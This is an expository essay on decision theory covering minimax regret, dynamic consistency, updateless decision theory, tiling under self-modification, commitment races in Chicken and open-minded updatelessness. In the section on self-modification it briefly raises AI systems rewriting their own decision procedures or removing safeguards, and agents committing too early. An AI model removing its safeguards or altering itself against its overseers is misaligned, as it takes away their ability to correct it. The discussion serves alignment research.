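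Halpern and Leung use the example of a student who has an exam in two days. She can study on both days, play on the first and study on the second, or play on both. She doesn't know whether the exam will be hard, and she learns nothing more about it beforehand. With the illustrative payoffs below, the best she could get is 10 if the exam is hard and 8 if it is easy.

| | Hard exam | Easy exam | Largest regret on day one | Largest regret on day two |
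|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study both days | 10 | 0 | 8 | No longer possible |
| Play, then study | 4 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Play both days | 2 | 8 | 8 | 2 |

On the first day, she plans to play and then study, which has the smallest maximum regret. By the second day, she can no longer study on both days. The best remaining payoff if the exam is hard has fallen from 10 to 4, so she would regret playing again less in that case, and she plays. On the first day, she would have given up up to 2 units to make sure she studied on the second.

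She would keep to her plan if she still compared her options with the one she had lost. Her largest regrets on the second day would then be 6 for studying and 8 for playing. Halpern and Leung prove that if an agent learns nothing new and keeps forgone opportunities on its menu, it never reverses its preferences in this way. As in Machina's proposal, the agent stays consistent by taking account of something it can no longer have. If the agent does learn something new, it must still consider lost options to stay consistent, and its beliefs must also meet a condition similar to rectangularity.

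Minimax regret doesn't always create a demand for commitment. In *Pandora's Box Reopened*, Auster and Che (2026) study someone who pays to inspect options one at a time and wants to minimise her largest regret. They find that having more options can make her less willing to start searching. They first assume that she can commit to a search plan, but when all the options cost the same to inspect, their results still hold if she reconsiders at each step.

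### A rule for choosing treatments

Statisticians use minimax regret to design rules that assign a treatment to each possible trial result. Lim and Park asked whether a researcher would still want to follow such a rule after seeing the results. Their definition of dynamic consistency requires the choice planned before the trial (ex ante) to match the choice made after seeing the results (interim) with probability one.

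Minimax regret doesn't start from a prior that she could update, so it isn't obvious what standard she should use for the interim choice. She could start with the set of all priors and update each one, but if every state could have produced the data, she would end up with the same set and learn nothing.

Lim and Park find a standard by treating the problem as a game in which nature chooses a prior to maximise the researcher's expected regret, and the researcher chooses a rule to minimise it. Nature's equilibrium choice is called a least favourable prior. The researcher's rule has the highest expected utility under that prior. By the earlier proof about updating, the action it prescribes is therefore also the best one after she updates, with probability one under the prior. Someone who sticks to the rule thus acts as if she held this prior, and she can ask whether anyone could reasonably believe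 it after seeing the data.

They apply this test to an example that Stoye published in 2009. In a trial that assigns patients by tossing a fair coin, 1,000 people receive the old treatment and 550 recover, while 100 receive the new treatment and 99 recover. The minimax regret rule in effect gives the new treatment a point for each patient who recovers on it and each patient who doesn't recover on the old one, and adopts it if its points exceed half the number of patients. The new treatment scores 99 + 450 = 549, just short of half of 1,100, so the rule keeps the old treatment, even though 55% of patients recovered on it and 99% on the new one.

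Every least favourable prior for this problem assigns probability 1 to a difference of about 2.3 percentage points between the two success rates, in one direction or the other. The estimated difference in the trial is 44 points, with a standard error of less than 2. Hardly anyone could hold such a prior after seeing these results, so Lim and Park expect researchers to abandon the rule unless something external binds them to it.

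A fair coin would almost never split patients so unevenly, but a milder imbalance can have the same effect. Lim and Park applied the rule to an experiment with 500 men in Saudi Arabia. The experimenters told some of the men how many others actually supported women working outside the home, then recorded which men signed their wives up for a job-matching service. In one subgroup, 7 of the 30 men who received the information signed their wives up, compared with 1 of the 16 who didn't receive it. The minimax regret rule would withhold the information from such men, although a conventional one-sided test at the 5% level favours providing it. Lim and Park found 18 subgroups with this kind of conflict, though in 16 of them the result was significant only at the 10% level, and the subgroups overlap.

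Minimax regret implies that the researcher should want to bind herself before the trial. Lim and Park instead take the conflict as evidence against minimax regret. But when a researcher departs from minimax regret because she insists on statistical significance before adopting a treatment, they side with minimax regret and criticize the significance test as too cautious.

Their alternative is to start from the standard that the researcher will use after seeing the data. She needs a probability μ(o) for each possible result and a set Q(o) of beliefs that she will consider after it, such as those that fit within a confidence interval. If she judges by worst cases, she then values a policy at

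V(π) = Σₒ μ(o) × [min over P in Q(o) of EU(π(o) | P)].

This sum splits into a separate part for each observation, as in the earlier proof, so her value of commitment is zero. She can also minimize worst-case regret instead of maximizing worst-case utility. If she does this using a confidence interval around the estimated effect, she adopts whichever treatment had the higher success rate in the trial.

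Lim and Park call these criteria semi-Bayesian, because μ and Q needn't come from a single prior. This makes them easier to apply when a researcher has some idea of what results to expect but can't assign probabilities to every state that might produce them. It also allows her beliefs to conflict. Suppose the agent with the urn gives yellow a probability of 1/3 and keeps its whole range of beliefs about red and black after "not yellow". It values a plan to bet on red at 2/3 × $33.33 + 1/3 × $100 = $55.56 and a plan to bet on black at $33.33, so it bets on red without needing a commitment. But if yellow has a probability of 1/3, so does black, and the two bets should be equally good.

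## Choosing a whole policy from the prior

Updateless decision theory (UDT) aims to make commitments unnecessary by having the agent follow the policy that is best according to its prior. An agent that follows UDT therefore pays after heads in counterfactual mugging.

A resolute chooser would also pay, but only if she had made a plan before the toss. A follower of UDT works out what it would have planned, so it pays even if it learns about the game and the result at the same moment. *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* argues that an agent can't just make every worthwhile commitment at the outset, because it presumably can't think through every possible commitment the moment it comes into existence.

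An agent that follows UDT can still use what it learns. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* separates the question of what an agent should believe after an observation from the question of what it should maximise, and UDT answers the second. After a low barometer reading, a farmer who follows UDT can believe that a storm is 75% likely, but she harvests because the best policy prescribes harvesting after a low reading.

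### Two versions of the theory

Wei Dai introduced the theory in a 2009 post, *Towards a New Decision Theory*, which models the agent as a computer program with source code S. The program receives an input X, containing all its memories and sensory data, and must return an output Y. The agent treats the universe as a larger program that runs S, and considers how that larger program would run if S returned Y on input X. If a predictor runs a copy of S to forecast the agent's choice, the copy also returns Y. So does any other program that always gives the same answers as S.

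The agent may be unsure which universe it is in and how each possible universe would run, so it needs probabilities. It chooses the output Y that maximises

Σ P_Y(E) × U(E),

where E describes how all the universes it cares about might run, P_Y(E) is the probability of E if S returns Y on input X, and U(E) is its utility. Dai left open how an agent should assign probabilities to mathematical facts, such as what a given program will do, and simply assumed that it had some means of doing so.

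The agent doesn't set a universe's probability to zero, even when its input rules that universe out. It can ignore a universe where it never receives X and nothing depends on how it would respond to X, because that universe doesn't affect the comparison between outputs. In counterfactual mugging, an agent that sees heads can't ignore tails, because its response to heads determines what it receives after tails. In Dai's version, the agent starts with $100. It is asked for all of it after heads, and it receives $10,000 after tails if it is predicted to pay after heads. If the prediction is accurate, an agent that would pay ends with $5,050 on average, and one that would refuse ends with $100.

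Demski and colleagues write the rule more compactly. Let E[u | φ] be the agent's expected utility according to its prior, conditional on the supposition φ. After observing *o*, a follower of Dai's original theory, now called UDT 1.0, takes the act *a* that maximises

UDT 1.0: E[u | I do *a* if I observe *o*].

A follower of EDT also conditions on actually having observed *o*.

In 2010, Dai proposed a revised version, UDT 1.1, which chooses all the acts together. The agent finds the policy π that maximises

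UDT 1.1: E[u | my policy is π]

and then does π(o). McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, sets out the order of the steps. The agent calculates the expected utility of every policy without using its input, and only then looks up what the best policy prescribes for the input it received. If it remembers that policy, it never has to calculate an expected utility again.

Like EDT, both versions treat the agent's own choice as evidence. A follower of UDT therefore takes one box in Newcomb's problem even after the forecast. If the boxes are transparent, it leaves the $1,000 behind even when it sees the million, because that policy has the higher expected payoff under the prior.

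The agent must not know its own policy in advance. If it were already certain that it would pay, supposing that it refuses would contradict what it knew, so it couldn't calculate the expected utility of refusing.

### The red and green buttons

UDT 1.0 can fail when the payoff depends on a combination of choices. Demski and colleagues describe an agent that must press a red or a green button. The experimenter then erases its memory of the choice, tells it that this is the second time, and asks it to choose again. The agent receives $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise. It knows these rules throughout.

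| | Other choice is green | Other choice is red |
|---|---|---|
| Press green | $10 | $0 |
| Press red | $0 | $5 |

Let *r* be the probability that the other choice is red, and suppose for now that the agent learns nothing about the other choice from its present one. Pressing red is then worth $5*r* and pressing green is worth $10 × (1 − *r*). Red is better if 5*r* > 10 − 10*r*, so UDT 1.0 recommends red whenever *r* is above 2/3.

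If *r* is 0.9, for example, red is worth $4.50 and green is worth $1, so the agent presses red. It reasons the same way on the other occasion and presses red again. It ends up with $5, and its pessimism about its other choice was justified. Before the experiment, an agent that foresaw this would have paid up to $5 to bind itself to press green both times.

The agent evaluated both choices from its prior, so updating didn't cause the poor result. The agent's two choices are like the moves of two players who want the same thing. Pressing red twice is a Nash equilibrium, because changing only one of the choices would reduce the payoff from $5 to nothing. UDT 1.1 avoids the $5 outcome by comparing all four possible policies and choosing the best one, which is to press green both times for $10.

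UDT 1.0 also gets the right answer if the agent is confident that its two choices will match, because green is then worth $10 and red $5. Demski and colleagues point out that UDT 1.0 would choose green every time if the agent couldn't tell the two occasions apart. It would then have only one observation to respond to, so choosing an act for that observation would determine the whole policy. The absent-minded driver can't tell his two exits apart, so the two versions of UDT agree in his case.

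But Dai's 2010 example shows that expecting one's choices to match isn't always enough. A predictor tells an agent that she has copied it and numbered the copies 1 and 2. Each copy must choose A or B without communicating with the other. If they choose differently, each gets $10. Otherwise, they get nothing.

Suppose copy 1 uses UDT 1.0. A and B are both worth nothing if it expects copy 2 to make the same choice, and both worth $10 if it expects copy 2 to make the opposite choice. It has no reason to prefer either letter, so it might as well choose A. Copy 2 reasons identically and also chooses A, so neither gets anything.

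With UDT 1.1, each copy considers policies that can depend on its number. Two of the four policies are worth $10: "A if I am 1, B if I am 2" and the reverse. If both copies break the tie the same way, they follow the same policy and choose different letters.

### Why UDT 1.1 gives no reason to modify oneself

If UDT 1.1 makes commitments unnecessary, an agent that follows it should not want to rewrite its own decision procedure. A procedure with this property is said to tile, by analogy with a tile that repeats across a floor. Demski and colleagues study tiling because it matters for AI safety. A safeguard achieves little if the AI system will later want to remove it. They also think tiling can test the rationality of agents in general, since a decision theory that recommends switching to another is in some sense inconsistent.

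Earlier work on tiling mostly considered agents that must prove that their actions meet some criterion. This work ran into Löb's theorem, which limits how far a formal system can prove that what it proves is true. Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that this obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities, though he didn't prove that such agents tile. Demski and colleagues offer several such tiling results for UDT, which they call "mathematical sketches" and present as preliminary.

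In their model, a self-modifying act forces the agent to respond in particular ways to particular observations. Every such act has a harmless imitation that looks the same from the outside. For instance, a robot that can rewire itself with a soldering iron can also pretend to do so.

We can then turn any self-modifying policy into one that produces the same outward behaviour without self-modification. We replace each self-modifying act with its imitation, and write into the policy the responses that the act would have forced. If some of those responses are self-modifying, we repeat the process. The result is called the effective policy. The model assumes that the process always ends and gives the same policy whatever order we make the replacements in.

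Suppose the robot can visit a workbench before it faces the red and green buttons. One policy is to rewire itself there so that it will press green both times. The corresponding effective policy is to pretend to rewire itself and then press green both times. If using the workbench is free, each policy earns $10.

The proof for UDT 1.1 generalises this example. It assumes policy fairness, meaning that a policy's expected utility depends only on the outward behaviour it produces.

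1. Take any policy π that involves self-modification, and let eff(π) be its effective policy.
2. The two policies produce the same outward behaviour.
3. By policy fairness, they have the same expected utility.
4. Since eff(π) involves no self-modification, π can't be better than every policy without self-modification.

UDT 1.1 therefore never strictly prefers to modify itself. It may be indifferent, as the robot is when rewiring is free. If using the workbench cost $1, the robot would do better to skip it and press green both times.

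The proof also covers modifications that an agent could make after an observation. Suppose an agent in counterfactual mugging has seen heads, and someone offers to rewire it so that it will refuse to pay. Accepting would save it $10, but its effective policy would then be to refuse after heads, which has an expected value of zero under the prior. An agent that follows UDT 1.1 therefore turns down the offer and pays.

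The earlier formula for the value of commitment gives the same result. Even without a commitment, a UDT 1.1 agent follows the available policy with the highest expected value under the prior, so commitment has zero value by that standard, however good or bad the prior is.

#### What the environment must not punish

An agent can have a reason to change its procedure if others respond to how it thinks. Suppose an inspector will read the agent's code and fine it $50 if it follows UDT, regardless of how it acts. In counterfactual mugging, following UDT is then worth $45 − $50 = −$5, while a procedure that updates and refuses to pay is worth $0. An agent following UDT would do better to rewrite itself before the inspection. Agents that update would have the same reason to rewrite themselves if the inspector fined them instead.

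We can invent an inspector like this for any procedure, so no procedure tiles in every environment. Demski and colleagues conclude that any tiling theorem seems to need some fairness assumption, since the environment could otherwise punish tiling. They consider it fair to punish an agent for walking east, because it can walk in another direction, but unfair to punish it for the programming language it is written in. In the soldering example, the inspector's fine breaks the proof at the third step, because rewiring and pretending to rewire no longer have the same value.

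An environment without inspectors can still violate fairness if time spent thinking lowers the agent's payoff. The investor with ten reports, for instance, has 2¹⁰²⁴ policies to compare. If her time was worth money, a quicker method that reached the same choices would leave her better off.

### Trusting a choice one cannot foresee

Demski and colleagues find their proof for UDT 1.1 unsatisfying. Because the agent chooses its whole policy in a single calculation, it never has to decide whether to trust a later choice. Even if it repeats the calculation each time it acts, it does no significant reasoning about its other selves. Demski and colleagues also think it is infeasible to build a powerful agent that settles every possible response at once. A realistic agent has to do some new thinking when it meets a new situation.

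They therefore want a result that satisfies what Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called the Vingean principle. According to this principle, a theory of trust should allow for an earlier self that can't predict what the later one will do. The earlier self would have to base its trust on more general facts about how the later self makes decisions.

UDT 1.0 looks more promising in this respect because an agent using it considers one response at a time and can be uncertain about the others. But it has the coordination problem from the button example. Suppose the agent thinks it will press red on the second occasion with probability 0.9. If it can rewire its later self to press green, rewiring and pressing green now is worth $10, while its best option without rewiring is worth $4.50. It would therefore pay up to $5.50 to modify itself.

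#### Assuming that the agent coordinates

One of their theorems rules out such cases by assuming policy coordination. Let π* be the policy the agent will actually follow. Policy coordination requires that if another policy is at least as good as π* overall, each act that policy prescribes also looks at least as good as the corresponding act of π* when the agent judges it separately. The agent with the buttons violates this assumption, because pressing green both times is better overall than pressing red both times, but each green press looks worse when judged separately.

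Together with policy fairness, this assumption implies that UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers a self-modifying act. If it did strictly prefer one after some observation, π* would include that act. By fairness, the effective version of π* would be equally good overall. By policy coordination, the harmless act this version prescribes after the same observation would look at least as good as the self-modifying one, which contradicts the strict preference.

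Demski and colleagues think the agent's trust in itself relies too heavily on policy coordination here. They write that the agent trusts itself because of "a bold and unjustifiable assumption that it believes its own decisions are good". They wanted the trust to come from the agent's understanding of its own procedure.

#### Reasoning about the later choice

Their next theorem comes closer to this, though it needs five assumptions:

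| Assumption | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Limited self-modification | Each self-modifying act changes the response to exactly one other observation, and can't force a further self-modification |
| Fine-grained fairness | Forcing a later act is worth the same as pretending to force it, given that the agent will perform the later act anyway |
| Knowledge of decision procedure | The agent is certain that it will follow UDT 1.0, though it may not know which act this will produce |
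| Action coordination | The agent is certain that the later act UDT 1.0 selects will be the one that belongs to the best pair of present and later acts |
| Faith in joint argmax | The agent expects to do at least as well by leaving the later act to be selected in this way as it would with the best pair it can identify now |

Suppose the robot has reached the first choice and can rewire itself to press green at the second. Fine-grained fairness implies that pressing green now and forcing green later is worth the same as pressing green now, given that the robot will press green later anyway. That is worth $10, and no other pair of acts is worth more. Faith in joint argmax implies that the robot can expect at least $10 if it presses green now and later does whatever belongs to the best pair. Action coordination implies that UDT 1.0 will select that later act, and knowledge of its procedure makes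 the robot certain that it will follow UDT 1.0. So pressing green without rewiring is also worth at least $10.

An agent that assigns a probability of 0.9 to pressing red later can't be certain both that it will follow UDT 1.0 and that UDT 1.0 will select green.

This theorem satisfies the Vingean principle, at least formally, because the agent doesn't need to know which acts it will choose later. But Demski and colleagues call the limits on self-modification "obviously severe". They suspect that these limits could be relaxed a good deal, but not completely for an agent that has to learn. Such an agent can't learn from experience whether a permanent change to itself was wise, because it never reaches a time when it has seen all the consequences.

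They also consider faith in joint argmax "rather strong". The agent's estimate of how well its later act will turn out has to be as high as if it knew what the act would be, though it doesn't have to know. They compare this to a chess player who knows how good her next move will be before she knows what the move is, and concede that the condition almost violates the Vingean principle. An agent that feared its later self would miscalculate could fail the condition, and might then have a good reason to commit to the later act in advance.

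Another difficulty is that the agent has to form expectations about its own expectations. Paul Christiano and colleagues have proposed a way for probabilities to refer to themselves without contradiction, but no computer could carry it out. Building the theorem on their proposal would make it more rigorous, but it would still be unrealistic.

### When UDT acts as if it had updated

A farmer who follows UDT can still use her barometer, because the best policy can depend on what she observes. UDT therefore often recommends the same act as updating. Demski and colleagues use a variation on counterfactual mugging to show when the two agree.

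The predictor now uses a coin whose chance of landing heads is unknown, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. Before the toss that counts, the agent watches *n* demonstration tosses. If *k* of them land heads, the probability that the next toss lands heads is (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2). The payments are the same as before.

What UDT recommends depends on how the predictor works out whether the agent would have paid. Suppose she asks what it would have done after heads *given the demonstration it actually saw*. If *h* is the probability of heads after that demonstration, a policy of paying is worth

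−$10 × h + $100 × (1 − h) = $100 − $110 × h.

This is positive if *h* is below 10/11. After nine heads in ten tosses, *h* is 10/12 and paying is worth about $8.33, so the agent pays. After ten heads in ten tosses, *h* is 11/12 and paying is worth about −$0.83, so it refuses.

Suppose instead that the predictor averages over all the demonstrations the agent might have seen before a toss that landed heads, and gives the $100 with a probability equal to the agent's overall chance of paying. The agent should now pay whatever the demonstration shows. Each demonstration *d* after which it would pay adds

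P(d | heads) × [0.5 × (−$10) + 0.5 × $100] = P(d | heads) × $45

to the value of its policy. The 0.5 is the prior probability of heads, averaged over every possible bias. The agent therefore decides as if the coin were fair, even after ten heads in a row.

The agent's reasons to pay after ten heads depend heavily on the predictor. Judged before the demonstration, a policy of paying in that case costs about 83 cents on average, because there is a 1/12 chance that all ten demonstration tosses and the final one will land heads. If the predictor takes the demonstration into account, the policy brings in only about 76 cents on average, since it earns the agent a reward only when ten heads are followed by tails. If the predictor instead averages over demonstrations, the policy brings in about $8.33, because being willing to pay after ten heads also makes the reward more likely after every other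 demonstration.

Demski and colleagues conclude that UDT 1.1 acts as if it had updated on a piece of information exactly when the predictor uses that information in its reasoning. When the predictor considers the actual demonstration, the agent in effect updates on the demonstration but not on the final toss. It still pays after seeing heads if *h* is below 10/11, whereas an agent that updated on everything would refuse.

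Whenever branch separability holds, UDT 1.1 leads to the same choices as updating and then following EDT, except in ties and after observations with a prior probability of zero. When separability holds only approximately, UDT 1.1 may still recommend the same act.

*Towards a New Decision Theory* (Dai, 2009) illustrates the agreement with an urn containing five red balls and five white ones. An agent watches someone draw the balls one at a time and, before each draw, states the probability that the next ball will be red. Its score for each draw is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour drawn. Its answer after one series of draws doesn't affect the later draws or its score after any other series. The policy with the highest average score is to state the proportion of the remaining balls that are red. The agent therefore begins with 1/2 and says 4/9 after one red ball, just as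 it would if it updated.

UDT 1.0 can go wrong because an agent that chooses one act at a time may treat that act as evidence about its other choices. Suppose the farmer follows UDT 1.0 and is certain that she will do the same thing whatever the barometer shows. When it shows "low", she takes harvesting to mean that she would also have harvested after a high reading, and waiting to mean that she would also have waited. Both policies are worth $60,000, so she sees no reason to harvest, although harvesting after a low reading and waiting after a high one is worth $74,000. Her act doesn't affect what happens after the other reading, but she believes the two choices will match. UDT 1.1 avoids this mistake because it evaluates the $74,000 policy directly.

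## What a commitment made in ignorance can cost

A commitment can protect an agent from its later choices, but it can also stop the agent from using what it learns. Suppose that an agent facing counterfactual mugging thinks the coin is fair and promises to pay $10 after heads, whatever else it finds out. It then learns that the coin lands heads 99% of the time. The promise now has an expected value of

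0.99 × (−$10) + 0.01 × $100 = −$8.90.

This promise calls for the same act whatever the agent learns. A contingent commitment instead specifies a response to each thing the agent might learn. Suppose the agent knows from the start that the coin has either a 99% or a 1% chance of landing heads, that the two are equally likely, and that someone will tell it which is true before the toss. The predictor takes this information into account when she predicts whether the agent would pay.

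| Commitment | Coin favours heads | Coin favours tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay whatever the bias | −$8.90 | $98.90 | $45.00 |
| Pay only if the coin favours tails | $0 | $98.90 | $49.45 |

Here the blunt promise is much better than no promise, but it is worth $4.45 less than the contingent one. If the agent were 95% sure that the coin favoured heads, the blunt promise would be worth −$3.51 and the contingent one about $4.95.

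A contingent policy specifies an act for each possible observation, and a blunt policy is the special case that specifies the same act for all of them. By the agent's own prior, the best contingent policy is therefore at least as good as the best blunt one. An agent that commits to the best contingent policy can still do badly if its prior is badly mistaken or omits something the agent never thought of, or if the agent chose the policy before it had finished reasoning.

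### Evidence that comes too late

Two farmers who disagree about how well a barometer predicts storms will usually agree after enough seasons of readings. An agent that follows UDT learns in the same way if branch separability holds, because it then acts as if it had updated. *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* argues that although reasonable priors tend to converge in practice, updatelessness makes this less reassuring.

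Suppose the predictor returns every week for 100 weeks about the same coin toss. The coin landed heads, so she asks the agent for $10 each week. If it had landed tails, she would have given the agent $100 for each week in which it would have paid after heads. Paying every week has an expected value of 100 × $45 = $4,500 under a prior that treats the coin as fair, so an agent that follows UDT keeps paying. It loses $1,000 in total, even though it knew from the first week that the coin had landed heads.

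If the coin was fair, the agent can defend this as a good bet that it lost. But suppose the agent was wrongly certain the coin was fair, and a better-informed observer would have put the chance of heads at 99%. By the observer's estimate, the policy had an expected value of −$890. The agent will never correct the mistake, because it judges its policy by a prior that no evidence can change.

A prior can also give weight to a world that the agent later knows it doesn't live in. A discussion of *In defense of open-minded UDT* concerns lizards who reward agents for rejecting counterfactual muggings in other worlds. Suppose an agent's prior gives a one-in-a-thousand chance that it is born among these lizards, who would pay it $1 million for being disposed to refuse on Earth. By that prior, refusing is worth $1,000 and paying is worth 0.999 × $45, or about $45. The agent will refuse on Earth for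 the rest of its life, even though it has seen that the lizards aren't there. This differs from the case of No-mega, who also rewarded refusal but whom the agent might still have met.

A defender of UDT can say the agent has good reason to refuse, since it gives up about $45 for the sake of $1,000. This is persuasive if one in a thousand was a sensible probability. But an agent that has to discover what kind of world it is in needs a broad prior, which will include many strange possibilities that nobody has examined closely. Some may involve rewards large enough to determine what the agent does everywhere else.

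The agent could limit the damage from a bad prior by updating on each observation only after a delay. With a delay of a year, it would pay the weekly predictor 52 times and then stop. But the delay also gives the agent a reason to commit at the outset to never updating. By its original prior, updating after a year is worth $2,340 and never updating is worth $4,500, so it would pay up to $2,160 to make that commitment.

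### How far back to go

A follower of UDT acts on an earlier prior, but *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* reports that updateless decision theorists disagree about which one. The strongest view is that the agent should go back as far as possible, even to before it existed, because someone may have examined its code when deciding whether to create it. An agent that starts from a later prior gives up the chance to benefit from having been predictable to that person.

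Before the agent existed, it knew nothing about the universe except what it might have worked out by pure reason. The earlier the prior, the more the agent depends on guesses made without evidence. One could defend such an early prior by supposing that every mathematically possible universe exists, so that the agent should do well across all of them. According to the post, there is no direct reason to believe this, and agents that cared about all those universes would probably lose out in this universe to agents that cared only about this one.

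The agent could instead start from a time shortly after its creation, when it knows the basic facts about its universe. The post also proposes Son of EDT, which makes commitments as it goes along, using everything it knows at the time. Son of EDT should do well in the Newcomb-like problems it anticipates, which the post defends as all one can reasonably ask.

Son of EDT doesn't entirely avoid the problem, because an agent that can freely alter itself might start doing so at the moment of its creation, when it knows almost nothing. The post compares this to giving a newborn a screwdriver to modify itself with. A suitable prior might make nearly every commitment look bad until the agent had learned enough to judge, but nobody has yet shown how to construct such a prior.

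### Mistakes about mathematics

An agent can be uncertain about something even if it has all the evidence it needs to work out the answer. Suppose the predictor replaces the coin with the trillionth binary digit of pi, counting 0 as heads and 1 as tails. Before calculating the digit, the agent gives each value a probability of one half, so a policy of paying is again worth $45. Once the agent has calculated that it is 0, it can save $10 by refusing.

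An agent that is updateless about mathematics keeps using the probabilities it had before the calculation, which can be profitable. If the predictor plays the game with 1,000 different digits, about half of them 0, an agent that always pays will lose about $5,000 and gain about $50,000. An agent that works out each digit and then does what looks best will get nothing.

But the early probabilities may be poor. Suppose the agent once gave even odds to 91 being prime, and the predictor now asks for $10 because it isn't. At those odds, a policy of paying had an expected value of $45. But 91 is 7 × 13, so the agent would not have collected the $100 in any possible world. *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* objects that an agent of this kind may follow a foolish strategy forever because it was once wrong about mathematics.

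It is also hard to say how such an agent would work. An agent that is updateless only about observations can choose in advance how to respond to each possible observation. It can't do the same for every piece of mathematics it might later learn, because its later self will understand proofs and calculations that its present self can't. Its present self has to hand control to a more capable agent whose reasoning it doesn't fully understand. In comments on *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, Wei Dai recalled that UDT had looked like a clear advance in its early days, before anyone knew how long its open problems would last.

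An agent could compromise by updating on its calculations but not on its observations. It would then have no reason to avoid thinking clearly, and it would still pay after an ordinary coin toss. It would lose the $45,000 from the series of digits unless it anticipated the series and found some other way to commit. The boundary between calculation and observation is also blurred, since an agent that reads an answer off a pocket calculator learns mathematics by observation. And when agents try to predict each other, much of what they learn comes from calculation.

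### Two drivers in a hurry

In the game of Chicken, two drivers, Alice and Bob, race towards each other, and each must swerve or drive straight. The first number in each cell below is Alice's payoff and the second is Bob's.

| | Bob swerves | Bob drives straight |
|---|---|---|
| Alice swerves | −0.5, −0.5 | −1, 0 |
| Alice drives straight | 0, −1 | −10, −10 |

If Alice throws her steering wheel out of the window and Bob sees her do it, he will swerve, because −1 is better than −10, and she gets 0. Like Schelling's house buyer, she gains from being unable to give way. Bob can do the same to her if he acts first. If both throw out their steering wheels before either sees what the other has done, they crash.

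Suppose Alice thinks there is a probability *b* that Bob has already bound himself. If she binds herself too, she expects −10*b*. If she waits, she will swerve, and so will Bob unless he has bound himself, so she expects

−1 × b − 0.5 × (1 − b) = −0.5 − 0.5b.

A driver does better to bind herself if *b*, the chance that the other driver binds herself, is less than 1/19, or about 5%. If each driver puts *b* at 4%, each expects −0.40 from binding and −0.52 from waiting, so both throw out their steering wheels and each gets −10. Each calculated correctly, but from a low estimate of how likely the other was to reason the same way.

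Two agents might both benefit from more time to think, but each may fear that the other will use it to commit first. *The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes this danger for agents that consider only consequences and so ignore whether someone created their situation by behaving badly. Such agents give in to commitments they learn about, which gives everyone a reason to commit early. Kokotajlo worries that AI systems might commit before they know enough to do so wisely.

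If the drivers can predict each other, the race to commit doesn't necessarily depend on who acts first. Alice may predict that Bob will drive straight and decide to swerve, and Bob may drive straight because he foresaw this. She would then have done better to commit to driving straight before thinking about him. This gives her a reason to decide while she knows as little as possible, when she is most likely to decide badly.

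#### Making bullying unprofitable

Alice can discourage Bob from binding himself without committing to a certain crash. Suppose she tells him that if he throws out his steering wheel, she will usually swerve but will drive straight with a probability of 6%. Bob can then expect −0.6 from binding himself, which is slightly worse than the −0.5 he gets if both swerve. If he binds himself anyway, Alice can expect 0.94 × (−1) + 0.06 × (−10) = −1.54, which is 0.54 less than she would get by always giving way.

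This works only if Bob takes her policy into account before he commits. It also assumes they agree on which outcomes are fair. In a dispute over money, one side may think an equal split is fair while the other thinks its greater need entitles it to more. Each may then see the other's reasonable demand as bullying and carry out the punishment it has prepared. A small chance of conflict limits the harm from such misunderstandings, whereas a commitment to punish every time would make them very harmful.

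*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* takes a more optimistic view of such races among artificial superintelligences. It argues that agents committed too rigidly for anyone to negotiate with them have no power in bargains that depend on mutual prediction. Such agents are either no more intelligent than a rock or the creations of more intelligent beings, in which case the bargain will be with those beings instead. This is a reason not to give in to every stubborn opponent, but it helps less when two intelligent agents each commit before learning what the other has done, a risk the post acknowledges.

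### Learning something without acting on it

Defenders of UDT can argue that its followers have no need to fear learning about an opponent, because what they learn doesn't make them abandon their policy. Alice can watch Bob throw out his steering wheel and still drive straight, if that is what her policy prescribes. An agent that updates would swerve once it saw what Bob had done, so it might pay to be blindfolded.

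This is a good answer to the charge that updateless agents fear information, but it doesn't settle the harder question of when Alice's act *should* depend on what she sees. If she swerves whenever Bob has bound himself, she avoids a crash but gives him a reason to bind himself. If she always drives straight, she can't be bullied, but she will crash into anyone who has bound himself regardless of her policy. She has to weigh these dangers using only her prior, because she is still deciding whether to act on what she sees.

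It doesn't help Alice to learn everything first and then decide which information to use. If that decision depends on what she has learned about Bob, he can influence it through his actions. If it doesn't, she is still following a policy she chose from her prior. Two updateless agents with different priors may also choose policies that clash, even if each agent's policy is the best one according to its own prior.

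Greater intelligence might help agents find safe ways to coordinate, but it would also help them exploit each other more effectively. If an agent's opponents improve as much as it does, the problem won't necessarily get easier as they all become more capable, and it may get harder.

### What Alice hadn't thought of

An agent may have no prior probability for a possibility because she has never thought of it. *Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023) calls this unawareness, and gives the example of a board game player who doesn't know one of the rules. When she discovers the rule, she can't update in the usual way, because she had no earlier probability for it.

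They illustrate the problem with a version of Chicken in which Alice's opponent moves first and predicts her perfectly. An ordinary opponent swerves if he foresees that she would drive straight whatever he did, and drives straight if he foresees that she would give way. A "crazy" opponent drives straight regardless. Let *c* be the prior probability that he is crazy.

| Alice's policy | Ordinary opponent | Crazy opponent | Expected utility |
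|---|---|---|---|
| Always drive straight | 0 | −10 | −10c |
| Swerve if he drives straight | −1 | −1 | −1 |

If Alice knows about both types, she should always drive straight when *c* is below 1/10, and otherwise be ready to swerve. But suppose it has never occurred to her that an opponent might be crazy. She adopts the policy of always driving straight and expects to get 0. Then she sees her opponent drive straight, which she had thought impossible, and realizes that he may be crazy.

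A closed-minded agent sticks to its policy and crashes. Macé and colleagues point out that this is dynamically consistent but clearly undesirable, and that it isn't always clear what the old policy prescribes in a situation the agent had never conceived of. An open-minded agent works out what prior it should have started with if it had already thought of everything it has thought of since. It then follows the policy that is best under that prior, among those still available.

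Suppose Alice decides that she should have given each type a probability of one half. Driving straight was then worth −5, so she swerves. If she instead decides that *c* should have been 0.05, driving straight was worth −0.5, and she drives straight even though she can see her opponent doing the same. An agent that updated on what it saw would compare −10 with −1 and swerve in both cases. An open-minded Alice revises her prior, but she still uses that prior to choose her policy.

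#### Putting ideas into her head

An ordinary opponent can take advantage of an open-minded Alice. If he foresees that seeing him drive straight will make her think of crazy drivers and swerve, he will drive straight for that reason. She then gets −1, when she would have got 0 if she had been certain to ignore the new possibility.

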